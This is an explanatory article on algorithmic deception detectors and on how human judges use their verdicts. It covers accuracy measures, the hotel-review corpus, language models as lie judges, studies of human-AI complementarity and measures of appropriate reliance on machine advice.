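# Algorithmic deception detectors as aids to human judges

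## How people and machines judge lies

An algorithmic deception detector is a computer program that takes a statement, usually written, and labels it truthful or deceptive, or estimates the probability that it is deceptive. Psychologists and computer scientists have been building such detectors for about twenty-five years, most often for fake online reviews, but also for police interviews, court testimony and financial fraud. When a verdict has consequences, a person usually makes the final decision. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pointed out that American courts bar technological aids to lie detection and leave jurors to judge a witness's credibility. Since about 2019, experimenters have studied partial automation, in which a person sees the detector's verdict and then gives their own. People now also judge the honesty of AI models this way, with the help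 of other AI systems.

### One hundred statements

In each experiment, somebody makes a statement that the experimenter knows to be true or false, and a judge who does not know calls it a lie or the truth. An unaided judge has only the statement, while an aided judge also has a detector's output. The table below shows the average unaided judge's verdicts in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies), scaled to 100 statements and rounded to whole numbers.

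| | Judge says "lie" | Judge says "truth" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 24 | 26 | 50 |
| Truths | 19 | 31 | 50 |
| Total | 43 | 57 | 100 |

Half of these 100 statements are lies, so the *base rate* is 50 percent. The judge catches 24 of the 50 lies, a *lie detection rate* of 48 percent, and mistakes 19 of the 50 truths for lies, a *false accusation rate* of 38 percent. In total, the judge calls 43 of the 100 statements lies, an *accusation rate* of 43 percent. Of those 43 accusations, 24 are correct, so the *accuracy of accusations* is 56 percent. *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The judge is right about 24 lies and 31 truths, so accuracy is 55 percent.

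These quantities hang together. With b for the base rate, D for the lie detection rate and F for the false accusation rate,

accuracy = b × D + (1 − b) × (1 − F).

A judge who believes everybody has D = 0 and F = 0. That judge scores 50 percent in the table and would score 90 percent on a set where one statement in ten is a lie, while catching no liars in either case. Accuracy therefore means little without knowing the base rate. The same is true of the accuracy of accusations, which falls as lies become rarer.

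In many experiments, judges rate how suspicious they are, for example on a slider from 0 to 100, and most detectors produce a probability. For ratings like these, researchers report the *AUC* (area under the curve). They pair every lie with every truth, which makes 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs here, and calculate the share of pairs in which the lie has the higher deception rating, counting ties as half. This share is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a more deceptive rating than a randomly chosen truth. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC does not depend on the cutoff between "lie" and "truth". A judge who rates every lie 40 and every truth 20 has an AUC of 1, but accuses nobody if the cutoff is 50.

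### What people manage unaided

Bond and DePaulo pooled results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people judged 16 messages from 16 strangers. The messages were usually on video with sound and lasted a little under a minute. The judges had no training or aids. On average they were right 54 percent of the time, recognising 61 percent of truths and 47 percent of lies. Average accuracy in the 292 groups ranged from 31 to 73 percent, but much of that spread comes from small samples. Once Bond and DePaulo allowed for this, the standard deviation between studies was only 4.5 percentage points.

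Truth bias is the tendency to judge more statements truthful than actually are. It raises a judge's accuracy on truths and lowers it on lies without changing the ability to tell them apart. In the pooled studies, judges called 57 percent of messages true, though in most studies only half were. Groups that caught more lies tended to recognise fewer truths (a correlation of −0.53), while the share of "true" verdicts was unrelated to overall accuracy. Studies differed mainly in how suspicious the judges were, and very little in how well they could tell truths from lies.

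Suspicion in turn seems to depend on the consequences of a mistake. People can mistake a truth for a lie or a lie for the truth, and *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* (Schindler and Reinhard, 2015) reviews evidence that they tend to avoid whichever error they consider worse. Falsely accusing a friend can end the friendship, whereas a police officer may consider it much worse to believe a liar. Some studies of police officers have found a bias towards calling statements false.

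Bond and DePaulo point out that people detect lies reliably better than chance, contrary to the common claim that they cannot detect them at all. The advantage is about 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than most effects in social psychology. But for someone judging a single statement, 54 percent accuracy is close to a coin toss.

### How a text detector is built

Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, followed the usual procedure. They first collected statements they knew to be truthful or deceptive. Some people recruited online described their own most significant activity planned for the coming week. Others received another participant's activity, which did not apply to them, and wrote as if it were their own. This gave 1,640 usable statements.

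The next step turns each statement into a row of numbers, called its features. The simplest features are counts of words and short word sequences. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that psychologists have long used, groups words into categories such as pronouns, emotion or space and measures how much of a text falls into each. Kleinberg and Verschuere used LIWC's 93 categories. Newer detectors often use embeddings from a language model as features. These are long lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

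Kleinberg and Verschuere then set aside 327 statements, a fifth of the total, and trained the detector on the other 1,313. Training adjusts a formula until its output fits the known labels. In a linear classifier, the formula is a weighted sum with one weight per feature, so some words push the total towards "lie" and others towards "truth". Kleinberg and Verschuere used a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees. Any such formula can also fit chance patterns in its training data, so the detector was tested on the 327 statements left out of training.

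For each statement, the detector gives a probability of deception, and a threshold, commonly 0.5, converts the probability into a verdict. A higher threshold produces fewer false accusations but also catches fewer lies. At its threshold, this detector was 69 percent accurate, flagging 76 percent of the lies and 40 percent of the truths. Its AUC was 0.75. Unaided people who judged nearly the same set were right 50 percent of the time and caught 24 percent of the lies.

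That detector is slightly less accurate than average. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) pooled results from 3,653 text detectors and found an average accuracy of 74.4 percent on sets with equal numbers of lies and truths. The gap of twenty points between this and the human 54 percent is hard to interpret, because most of Bond and DePaulo's judges watched strangers on video, while the detectors processed text from quite different tasks. Comparisons on the same statements, such as Kleinberg and Verschuere's, are better evidence. They also favour the machine, but the margin depends heavily on the statements.

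### The hotel reviews and their weakness

A detector can be no better than its labels, and trustworthy labels are scarce. Loconte and colleagues found that only 12 percent of reports used statements that the experimenter could check, such as descriptions of an object or a video. Another 38 percent told participants to lie or tell the truth and relied on them to comply. In 26 percent, the researchers inferred the label, for instance from a court's decision or human raters' impressions, so the labels depended on the same human judgment that the detector is meant to improve on.

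The most reused collection consists of hotel reviews. To get reviews that were certainly fake, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, paid 400 people a dollar each to write them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The writers were asked to imagine that they worked in a hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a glowing review, written as if by a guest. The reviews covered 20 popular Chicago hotels. For the truthful half, Ott and colleagues started with 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. They removed reviews with fewer than five stars, very short reviews, non-English reviews, and those by first-time reviewers, which seemed more likely to be fake. From the rest, they drew 400 that matched the fake reviews in length. Nobody confirmed that these guests had stayed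 at the hotels, so the truthful labels are a presumption based on this filtering.

Ott, Cardie and Hancock added negative reviews to the collection in *Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam* (2013). The full corpus has 800 genuine and 800 invented reviews, half of each positive and half negative, according to *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021).

Detectors do very well on this task. The best classifier in the 2011 work, a linear one that combined LIWC categories with counts of words and word pairs, was 89.8 percent accurate, and word counts alone gave 88.4 percent. Three students who judged 160 of the reviews scored 62, 57 and 53 percent. All three showed a truth bias, and one of them called fewer than 12 percent of the reviews deceptive. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, trained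 a similar word-based classifier on 80 percent of the full corpus and reached 87 percent on the other 320 reviews. They chose the task as a convenient setting for studying aided judges, and warned against assuming that the high accuracy extends to deception in general.

The warning is justified because, as Kleinberg and Verschuere observe, the genuine reviewers had been to the hotel and the paid writers had not, so a classifier may detect knowledge of the hotel rather than lying. The word weights that Ott and colleagues published fit this explanation. "Bathroom", "floor", "small" and "location" count towards a genuine review, while "vacation", "experience", "my husband" and the name of the city count towards a fake. Ott and colleagues tested their classifiers only on hotels absent from the training data, so the classifiers could not rely on memorised facts about a single hotel, but they could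 still use general differences between guests and non-guests. Loconte and colleagues add that the genuine and fake reviews came from different websites, and hence from different sorts of writers.

Signs that a reviewer was never at the hotel are useful to a booking site that wants to remove reviews by people who never stayed. They would be of little help in detecting fake reviews by a hotel manager who knows the building well.

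The cues can even reverse from one kind of lie to another. Earlier research had linked lying to more negative emotion words and less use of "I". Ott and colleagues found the opposite on both counts in invented positive reviews, plausibly because the writers were trying to sound delighted and to place themselves at the scene. Weights fitted to one kind of lie can therefore have the wrong sign for another. Loconte and colleagues report that accuracy drops by 4.7 points on average when researchers test a detector on a different dataset. In some studies it fell to chance, for example when a detector trained on false opinions was tested on false intentions. Only about a quarter of the detectors in their review were tested on independent data. About a quarter of the reports used the hotel reviews, so the pooled 74 percent may overstate how well detectors perform.

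### Language models as judges of human lies

Most of these detectors date from a time when each research group trained its own classifier on its own corpus. Since 2022 it has become common to ask a general-purpose language model whether a statement is a lie. In the studies that Loconte and colleagues gathered, which run to March 2025, large language models scored 1.2 points lower than the older, simple statistical classifiers. Smaller language models, which researchers had typically trained further on labelled lies and truths, scored 3.5 points higher than those classifiers. That extra training may be the decisive difference, since a prompted model gets little or no information about the particular kind of lie.

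More recent models have produced similar results. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave 700 statements to four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The statements came from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court transcripts and interviews with students who denied cheating. Across 39,200 judgments, the models were 54.6 percent accurate and called 58.3 percent of the statements true, almost exactly the human averages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate and also the most likely to call a statement true.

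Every prompt in that experiment included the principles of one of seven psychological theories of deception. With truth-default theory, which holds that people believe one another unless something triggers doubt, the models called 88 percent of statements true. With the verifiability approach, which treats checkable details as a sign of honesty, they called 32 percent true. Accuracy stayed between 51 and 59 percent throughout. The choice of theory changed how readily the models called a statement true but barely changed how well they told lies from truths. Suspicion has much the same effect on people.

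Language models could do better than this result. Several of the theories concern facial expressions or nervous behaviour, which a transcript cannot show, and none of the four models is among the strongest of late 2026. The models also worked without labelled examples. Markowitz and Levine cite an experiment by Miah and colleagues (2025) in which examples helped, and in which accuracy reached nearly 80 percent on court transcripts but stayed slightly above chance on hotel reviews. The court figure is hard to interpret because researchers infer the labels of such transcripts from the outcome of the trial, so a model may be matching whatever persuaded the court. The hotel figure is far below the 87 percent that Lai and Tan's classifier reached using word counts, which suggests that much of what trained classifiers use is specific to that corpus and unavailable to a model that has seen few or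 none of its labels.

### How the verdict reaches the judge

Experimenters must decide how to present a detector's output to the person judging. The simplest way is to show it every time. In Lai and Tan's experiment, participants saw the predicted label, genuine or deceptive, with each review, and some also read that the machine was about 87 percent accurate. They then pressed one of two buttons to give their own judgment and were free to ignore the prediction.

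An experimenter can hide the detector's output until the judge asks for it. This is closer to life outside the laboratory, where people choose whether to consult a tool. It also complicates the analysis, because judges who ask may already be more suspicious than those who do not.

In Kleinberg and Verschuere's study, judges rated each statement on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). The slider started at 50 for unaided judges and at the detector's probability for that statement for aided judges, who therefore had to move it only if they disagreed with the detector. One aided group could move it anywhere. Another could move it by at most 10 points in either direction, so they could reverse the detector's verdict only when its probability was near 50.

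The judge can also decide without seeing the machine's output, and a fixed rule can then combine the two judgments. The rule can average them, or it can divide the work, as some content moderation systems do when they send only uncertain cases to human reviewers. Kleinberg and Verschuere checked whether such a division would have helped with their statements. The detector gave 180 of them, more than half of the test set, a probability between 0.40 and 0.60. On these uncertain cases, the detector was right 62 percent of the time and unaided people 53 percent.

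## Whether help from a machine makes judges more accurate

The claim that a detector helps a judge can mean two things. The weaker claim is that judges are more accurate with the detector than without it. The *assistance gain* is the accuracy of aided judges minus that of unaided judges. The stronger claim, *complementarity*, is that aided judges are more accurate than both unaided judges and the detector alone. If unaided judges are right 50 percent of the time, aided judges 70 percent and the detector 85 percent, the assistance gain is 20 points, but using the detector alone would give the most accurate verdicts.

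Which claim matters depends on whether the detector could make the decision alone. Where the law reserves the verdict for a person, the detector's value is the assistance gain, meaning how much more accurate people are with it than without it. A booking site that could remove suspicious reviews automatically also needs to know whether moderators using the detector are more accurate than the detector alone.

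### A large gain on the hotel reviews

Lai and Tan's experiment with the hotel reviews shows how much the two claims can differ. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 80 for each version of the task. After three practice reviews with answers, each worker judged 20 reviews and earned five cents per review, plus two cents for every correct verdict. In each version, five workers judged each of the 320 reviews on which the classifier had been 87 percent accurate.

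Some groups received hints without the classifier's verdict. One group saw the ten words with the largest weights highlighted in a single colour. Another saw a heatmap, with darker blue for heavier weights. The colours did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive". A third group saw two similar reviews from the training data, one genuine and one fake. Both kinds of highlighting raised accuracy slightly compared with unaided judges, but the similar reviews made no statistically significant difference. The small benefit of highlighting may have come from the practice reviews. One was a fake with "my" highlighted many times, and a participant reported looking for "my" and "I" from then on.

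The predicted label made much more difference, as the table shows.

| What the judge saw besides the review | Accuracy | Assistance gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% | – |
| Label | 61.9% | 10.8 points |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% | 18.6 points |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% | 21.4 points |
| Label and the statement that the machine is about 87% accurate | 74.6% | 23.5 points |

The machine's help improved accuracy in every row of the table, and the gains are large for a task on which people otherwise do no better than chance. But no group did as well as the machine alone. A participant who copied every label would have scored about 87 percent on average, 12 points more than the best group.

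The additions to the label seem to have worked largely by persuading people to follow it. Participants who saw the heatmap followed 78.7 percent of the predictions. Lai and Tan also tried a sham heatmap that coloured the same number of words at random. Participants who saw it followed 73.4 percent, still significantly more than those who saw the label alone. The difference between the two heatmaps suggests that people got some information from the real weights, but part of the effect came from merely seeing something that looked like an explanation.

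Statements about accuracy had a similar effect. Lai and Tan falsely told other groups that the machine was about 70, 60 or 50 percent accurate, without changing its predictions. People followed it a little less as the claimed figure fell, but even those told "50 percent" followed it more often and scored higher than those given no figure. With two possible answers, 50 percent accuracy is no better than chance, but participants apparently understood this only when Lai and Tan added that the machine "is correct 5 out of 10 times". The share of predictions they followed then fell by about 10 percent and their own accuracy by about 7 percent, back to roughly the level of the group without a figure.

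In this experiment, people who took "50 percent" as a recommendation did better than people who understood it, because the machine's true accuracy was 87 percent. A rise in judges' accuracy is therefore poor evidence that they have a sensible view of the machine, since they may only have deferred more to one that happened to be good.

Lai and Tan interpret their results as a trade-off between performance and human agency. They order the versions of the task from one where the person sees only the review to one where the machine decides alone, and accuracy rises towards the automated end. But they reject full automation for ethical and legal reasons, arguing for example that a government should not be able to block information automatically. They favour showing the label with a heatmap, which gave nearly the same accuracy as the label with a statement of strong performance, and which they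 consider a weaker form of pressure. The sham heatmap casts some doubt on whether the pressure is weaker, because if random colours also make people defer, a heatmap may influence them just as strongly but less openly.

The trade-off also depends on the task. When a machine is right 87 percent of the time and people are right 51 percent of the time, almost any increase in deference to the machine improves accuracy. If people could recognise the machine's mistakes, they could become more accurate by using their own judgment.

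### A near tie

An experiment by Harris (2019), which Kleinberg and Verschuere discuss, came closer to complementarity. Judges saw hotel reviews together with the verdicts of two classifiers, the review's score on each LIWC category, and the average score of all the reviews. They reached 95.1 percent accuracy, against 94.9 percent for the better classifier, a difference of three reviews out of the 3,000 in the experiment. Harris concluded that the combination worked better than the machine alone, while Kleinberg and Verschuere regard the two results as virtually the same.

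The high scores are also less impressive than they look, because only one review in ten was fake, so calling every review genuine would have been 90 percent accurate. Three people wrote all the fakes, so a classifier could have learned their writing styles. Kleinberg and Verschuere suspect that the classifiers were already so accurate that people had little room to improve on them (a ceiling effect). They also object that judges had to choose between two labels and could not see how certain a classifier was.

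Despite the tie, the human judges did contribute something. Harris had three people judge each review and took the majority verdict. These majorities overrode both classifiers on 72 reviews and were right on 55. They lost nearly all of this advantage on the reviews where the classifiers disagreed, because they sided with the less accurate classifier 64 percent of the time. The judges evidently noticed things that the classifiers missed, but they could not tell which classifier to trust more.

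### The average across many tasks

Two experiments on hotel reviews could be unrepresentative. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments covered many tasks besides deception, and the participants included doctors, students and online workers. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in Lai and Tan's experiment.

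The experiments used different measures of performance, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each comparison into Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A value of 0.5 means that one average is half a standard deviation higher than the other. The 106 experiments gave 370 comparisons because many had several conditions or measures.

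On average, combinations of people and machines did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). As on the hotel reviews, there was a substantial assistance gain but no complementarity.

The effect of combining human and machine, compared with the better of the two alone, depended on the type of task. It was −0.27 for decisions, where people choose among fixed options, and +0.19 for tasks in which people create something, such as a text or an image. The second figure is not reliably different from zero but is significantly higher than the first. Calling a statement true or false is a decision, the type of task in which the combination tends to do worse than the better of the two alone.

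Whether the people or the AI performed better alone mattered more. Where people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54, although the assistance gain was large (0.74). Deception detection usually belongs in the second group, because unaided people are close to chance. One would therefore expect the AI's advantage over people to produce both a large assistance gain and a failure of complementarity.

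Experiments in which people outperform the AI differ from the others in many ways, so comparing the two groups cannot prove that relative strength causes the difference in results. Results also varied enormously between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the comparisons with people alone, so the assistance gain of 0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs in the comparisons with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, and a bias towards publishing successes would make the true result there worse than −0.23.

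Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. The same three researchers have since built a meta-analysis that AI agents update automatically as new papers appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI and excludes simple classifiers, so its papers hardly overlap with the earlier ones. By October 2026 it contained 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Although these AI systems are far more capable than the earlier ones, people working with them again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few experimenters had measured the AI by itself. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers by hand at each step, so extraction errors could affect the exact values.

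### What it takes to beat the machine

A judge can improve on a detector only by disagreeing with it. Every disagreement either corrects a wrong verdict or spoils a correct one. Let C be the share of all statements on which the judge corrects the detector, and S the share on which the judge spoils its verdict. Then

accuracy of the pair = accuracy of the detector + C − S.

A judge and detector together are more accurate than the detector alone only if the judge corrects more of its verdicts than he or she spoils, which means being right in more than half of their disagreements. This is hard when the detector is good. If the detector is right 87 percent of the time, the judge can correct at most 13 verdicts in 100 and could wrongly overrule any of the other 87.

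In Lai and Tan's heatmap group, participants rejected about 21 of every 100 machine labels. Their accuracy was 14.5 points below the machine's, which implies that about 18 of those rejections replaced a correct label with a wrong one and only 3 corrected a wrong one. They therefore rejected 26 percent of the wrong labels and 21 percent of the correct ones. Lai and Tan found that people follow correct predictions somewhat more often than incorrect ones, but this slight ability to tell them apart falls far short of what complementarity requires.

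In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive general conditions for complementarity. It depends on whether each party can identify and correct the other's errors, and it is easier to achieve when the two tend to err on different cases. They also examined seven clinical studies and described a "dominance trap", in which people were less likely to correct the algorithm's remaining errors when it was far more accurate than they were.

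Donahue and colleagues prove in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) that a human and an algorithm together cannot outperform both members of the pair if one of them is better on every type of case. Their proof assumes that the joint verdict is a weighted compromise between the two, so that on each type of case the pair does no better than its stronger member. Under that assumption, a judge who is worse than the detector on every type of review, whether long or short, positive or negative, cannot improve on the detector's accuracy, but one who is worse on average and better on a recognisable type may improve it considerably.

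So the judge must have information that the detector's output does not already reflect. Kleinberg and Verschuere give the example of a traveller who says they will take the tube from Stansted Airport to London. A person who knows that the London Underground does not go to Stansted will become suspicious, but a classifier that counts words cannot detect the problem. Newer detectors based on language models can use such facts too, so the human judge has a smaller advantage over them.

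Advice can make a judge less accurate when it repeats information the judge already has. Suppose a judge distrusts a review because of its exclamation marks, and a detector flags it for the same reason. The judge may treat the flag as independent confirmation and count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake mathematically. In the model, the benefit of advice equals the value of its new information minus the loss from using it badly. When the overlap is moderate and the AI is weak, the loss exceeds the gain, and people do better without advice. If the AI keeps improving but people don't get better at using it, the AI alone eventually becomes the best option. This is a prediction from the model's assumptions, not an observed trend, but it fits the results on hotel reviews, where the machine alone did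 better than people who used it imperfectly.

Extra information is not enough if the judge cannot tell when it should decide the verdict. Knowing the detector's overall accuracy does not help much. According to Campagner and colleagues, Peng and colleagues (2025) proved that a rule for combining two verdicts generally cannot achieve complementarity if it uses only each party's overall accuracy. The judge needs some sign that the detector is wrong in the particular case.

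Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested how such a sign affects people. They used the hotel reviews and two image tasks, one of which was naming bird species. The "AI" was a script, which let them control its mistakes. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but on only 3 of 10 items from two troublesome groups, for an overall accuracy of 73 percent. Participants read that it was 90 percent accurate. Some also saw a warning with each troublesome item, such as a statement that the AI was only 20 percent accurate for that type.

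On the bird task, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues, who discuss this experiment, give 81 percent for people alone and 90 percent for the pair. Without warnings, many participants followed the AI when it confused two similar woodpeckers. Those who saw the warning looked again and identified more of these birds correctly. On the hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 percent and the pair 69 percent, below the AI's 73 percent. The warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews that carried them, but participants who saw warnings followed the AI more often on the other reviews, where it was usually right.

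Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the machine. Cabrera and colleagues point out that participants may not have known what to do when they doubted the machine's verdict on a review. People can check a doubtful bird identification by comparing the picture with the alternatives, but to check a verdict on a review they have only their own impression, which is barely better than a guess.

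Participants could instead have reversed the AI's verdict on every review with a warning. With only two possible answers, a verdict that is right 20 percent of the time is right 80 percent of the time when reversed. A participant who did this and followed the AI on the other reviews would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87 percent. The warnings therefore contained enough information for complementarity, even for someone with no ability to detect lies, but people seem to have treated them as a reason to think for themselves.

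### Advice that the judge can check

A recent experiment on legal documents produced a more favourable result, although the machine again did better than the human reviewers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt collection cases from Los Angeles. In a default judgment, the court rules for the plaintiff because the defendant has not responded. Someone at the court must first check that the plaintiff's documents meet the legal requirements, for instance that the debt is recent enough and that the records support the amount claimed. As in lie detection, the reviewer has to decide whether to believe a claim.

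The assistant in this experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to search the files and judge each requirement "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied". It quoted the passages it relied on, and a program checked that the quotations appeared in the documents. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed cases either with or without the assistant.

The assisted students were 5.3 points more accurate on average than the unaided students and took about a quarter less time. Averaged over the seven requirements, unaided students were right about 88 percent of the time, the assistant 93 percent and the assisted students 94 percent. The assisted students were more accurate than both the unaided students and the assistant on six requirements, and two points less accurate than the assistant on the other. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided.

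There is strong evidence that the assistant makes judges more accurate, but only weak evidence that a judge and the assistant together are more accurate than the assistant alone. The pair's lead over the assistant was between one and three points on each of the six requirements, and Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown it to be statistically significant. Three trained research assistants set the correct answers by majority vote and did not always agree, so differences this small could also reflect errors in those answers.

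Accuracy is a crude measure here because defects were rare. Each group's results cover 204 case reviews with seven requirements each, or 1,428 checks, and only 89 of these involved a real defect. A reviewer who approved everything would have found no defects but still been right about 94 percent of the time, as often as the assisted students. The breakdown of errors is a better measure of the assistant's contribution. Assisted students found 75 of the 89 defects, while unaided students found 67, and assisted students wrongly rejected about half as many sound documents.

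The quotations may explain why the pair at least kept up with the machine. Finding the date of a last payment in a file of about 55 pages takes time, but checking a date takes seconds once you know the page. A student could therefore catch the assistant's mistakes without being better than it at the whole task. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for other tasks in which people can verify an answer faster than they can produce one. The hotel reviews lack this advantage because no passage in a review settles whether its writer stayed at the hotel.

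## When judges follow the machine and when they should

A judge who cannot check a detector's verdict still has to accept or reject it. *Over-reliance* means following the machine when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. *Appropriate reliance*, as usually defined, means never doing either.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found little consensus on how to measure it. They also warn against using trust questionnaires as a substitute, since people can report high trust in a system just because it agrees with them.

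### Why agreement is a poor measure

The easiest thing to count is how often the judge's final verdict matches the machine's. Lai and Tan did this in their hotel review experiment and called the result trust. But a judge and a machine will often agree without any influence. Unaided participants in that experiment were right 51.1 percent of the time and the machine 87 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, 100 reviews divide up like this:

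| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 44.5 | 6.6 | 51.1 |
| Judge wrong | 42.5 | 6.4 | 48.9 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The judge and the machine agree on about 51 percent of the reviews before the judge sees any labels. Both are right on 44.5 percent and both are wrong on 6.4 percent, which also counts as agreement because there are only two possible answers. Participants who saw the label with a heatmap agreed with it 78.7 percent of the time, so the label's influence accounts for only about 28 of those 79 percentage points.

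The rate of agreement also doesn't show whether following the machine was wise. Suppose a judge agrees with this machine on 80 of 100 reviews and overrules it on the other 20. The judge is right 93 times if those 20 include all 13 of the machine's mistakes, but only 67 times if they include none. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the general point that the same rate of agreement can go with a range of accuracies.

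Better measures of reliance use cases where the judge and the machine initially disagree. The experimenter asks for a verdict, then shows the machine's advice and lets the judge revise. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of their 22 experiments. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance when the judge's initial verdict already matches the advice. When the two differ, one is right and the other is wrong, and the judge either adopts the machine's verdict or keeps the original one.

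Ten of the 22 experiments use two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of correct opposing advice that the judge adopts. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of incorrect opposing advice that the judge rejects. A judge who always switches scores 100 percent on the first and 0 on the second, and a judge who never switches scores the reverse, so neither measure is very informative alone. Another ten experiments use an older method, which counts every final verdict that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the judge had already made the same mistake before seeing the advice.

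### What advice does to accuracy

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the two rates in a formula for the accuracy of an aided judge. The paper draws on signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people perceive a signal from how ready they are to report one. Here the signal is that the machine's advice is correct. The hit rate (HR) is the rate at which judges adopt opposing advice that is correct, and the false alarm rate (FAR) is the rate at which they adopt opposing advice that is incorrect. The false alarm rate includes cases where incorrect advice leads a judge to accept a lie as true, as well as cases where it leads to a false accusation.

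Two further quantities follow from these rates:

discrimination: d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

response bias: c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. A judge who adopts correct and incorrect advice equally often has a discrimination (d′) of zero. A positive response bias (c) means that the judge generally tends to reject opposing advice, and a negative one means that the judge tends to accept it. Someone who adopts 84 percent of correct opposing advice and 50 percent of incorrect opposing advice has a d′ of about 1 and a c of about −0.5.

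Let pH be the accuracy of the unaided judge and pAI that of the machine. Then

accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)pAI·HR.

The first term covers cases where the judge and the machine are both right, so the judge has no reason to change. The second covers cases where the judge is right and rejects the machine's wrong advice. The third covers cases where the judge is wrong but adopts the machine's correct advice. If both are wrong, the final verdict is also wrong, since nothing prompts the judge to reconsider.

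For the hotel reviews, with pH = 0.511 and pAI = 0.87, this becomes

accuracy = 0.445 + 0.066(1 − FAR) + 0.425·HR.

The last coefficient is more than six times as large as the middle one, so adopting correct advice matters far more here than resisting incorrect advice. Now take a judge with no discrimination at all, who adopts opposing advice at the same rate r whether it is right or wrong. The formula shrinks to

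accuracy = pH + r(pAI − pH) = 0.511 + 0.359r.

This is a straight line from the judge's own accuracy at r = 0 to the machine's at r = 1. The table below shows how often judges would have to adopt the machine's answers indiscriminately to reach the accuracies that Lai and Tan observed.

| What the judge saw besides the review | Observed accuracy | Adoption rate needed without discrimination |
|---|---|---|
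| Label | 61.9% | 30% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% | 52% |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% | 60% |
| Label and stated accuracy of 87% | 74.6% | 65% |

Even the largest assistance gain in the experiment, 23.5 points, requires no discernment. The participants may have had a little, but the difference between how often they followed correct and incorrect labels was statistically significant in only two of the five groups that saw a label. Lai and Tan reported both the accuracy and the rate of agreement for the heatmap group, and solving the formula with those figures gives a hit rate of about 58 percent and a false alarm rate of about 49 percent. A judge who adopted the same amount of opposing advice at random would have scored about 71.5 percent, so discernment contributed roughly one of the group's 21.4 points and following the labels contributed the rest.

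The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the machine's, but a convincing fake could fool both. If their mistakes were correlated, the judge and the machine would disagree less often, leaving less room for discernment to help, and the two rates just calculated would change. The straight line for an undiscerning judge would not change, because it depends only on the difference between the two accuracies.

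A second difficulty is that Lai and Tan's participants saw the label from the start, so nobody observed them changing their minds. Berger and colleagues had to infer the adoption rates by comparing aided and unaided groups. If three of five unaided participants disagreed with the label on a review, and only two of five aided participants did, Berger and colleagues concluded that a third of the potential dissenters had switched. With five judgments per review in each group, such ratios are very noisy. They also set negative ratios to zero, which distorts the average further.

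### When switching is the better bet

A judge who disagrees with the machine should switch to its answer when the machine is more likely to be right about that case. On the hotel reviews, the machine is right in 42.5 of about 49 disagreements (87 percent), so a participant with no particular reason to doubt a label should have switched every time.

On other tasks, following the machine can easily be the wrong choice. One of the experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed asked people whether book reviews were positive or negative. People were right 88 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent, so by the same calculation the AI would be right in only 42 percent of disagreements. A judge who cannot tell good advice from bad should ignore that AI, even though it is nearly as accurate as the one for hotel reviews. If judge and machine are equally accurate, switching to the machine's answer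 does not change how accurate such a judge is.

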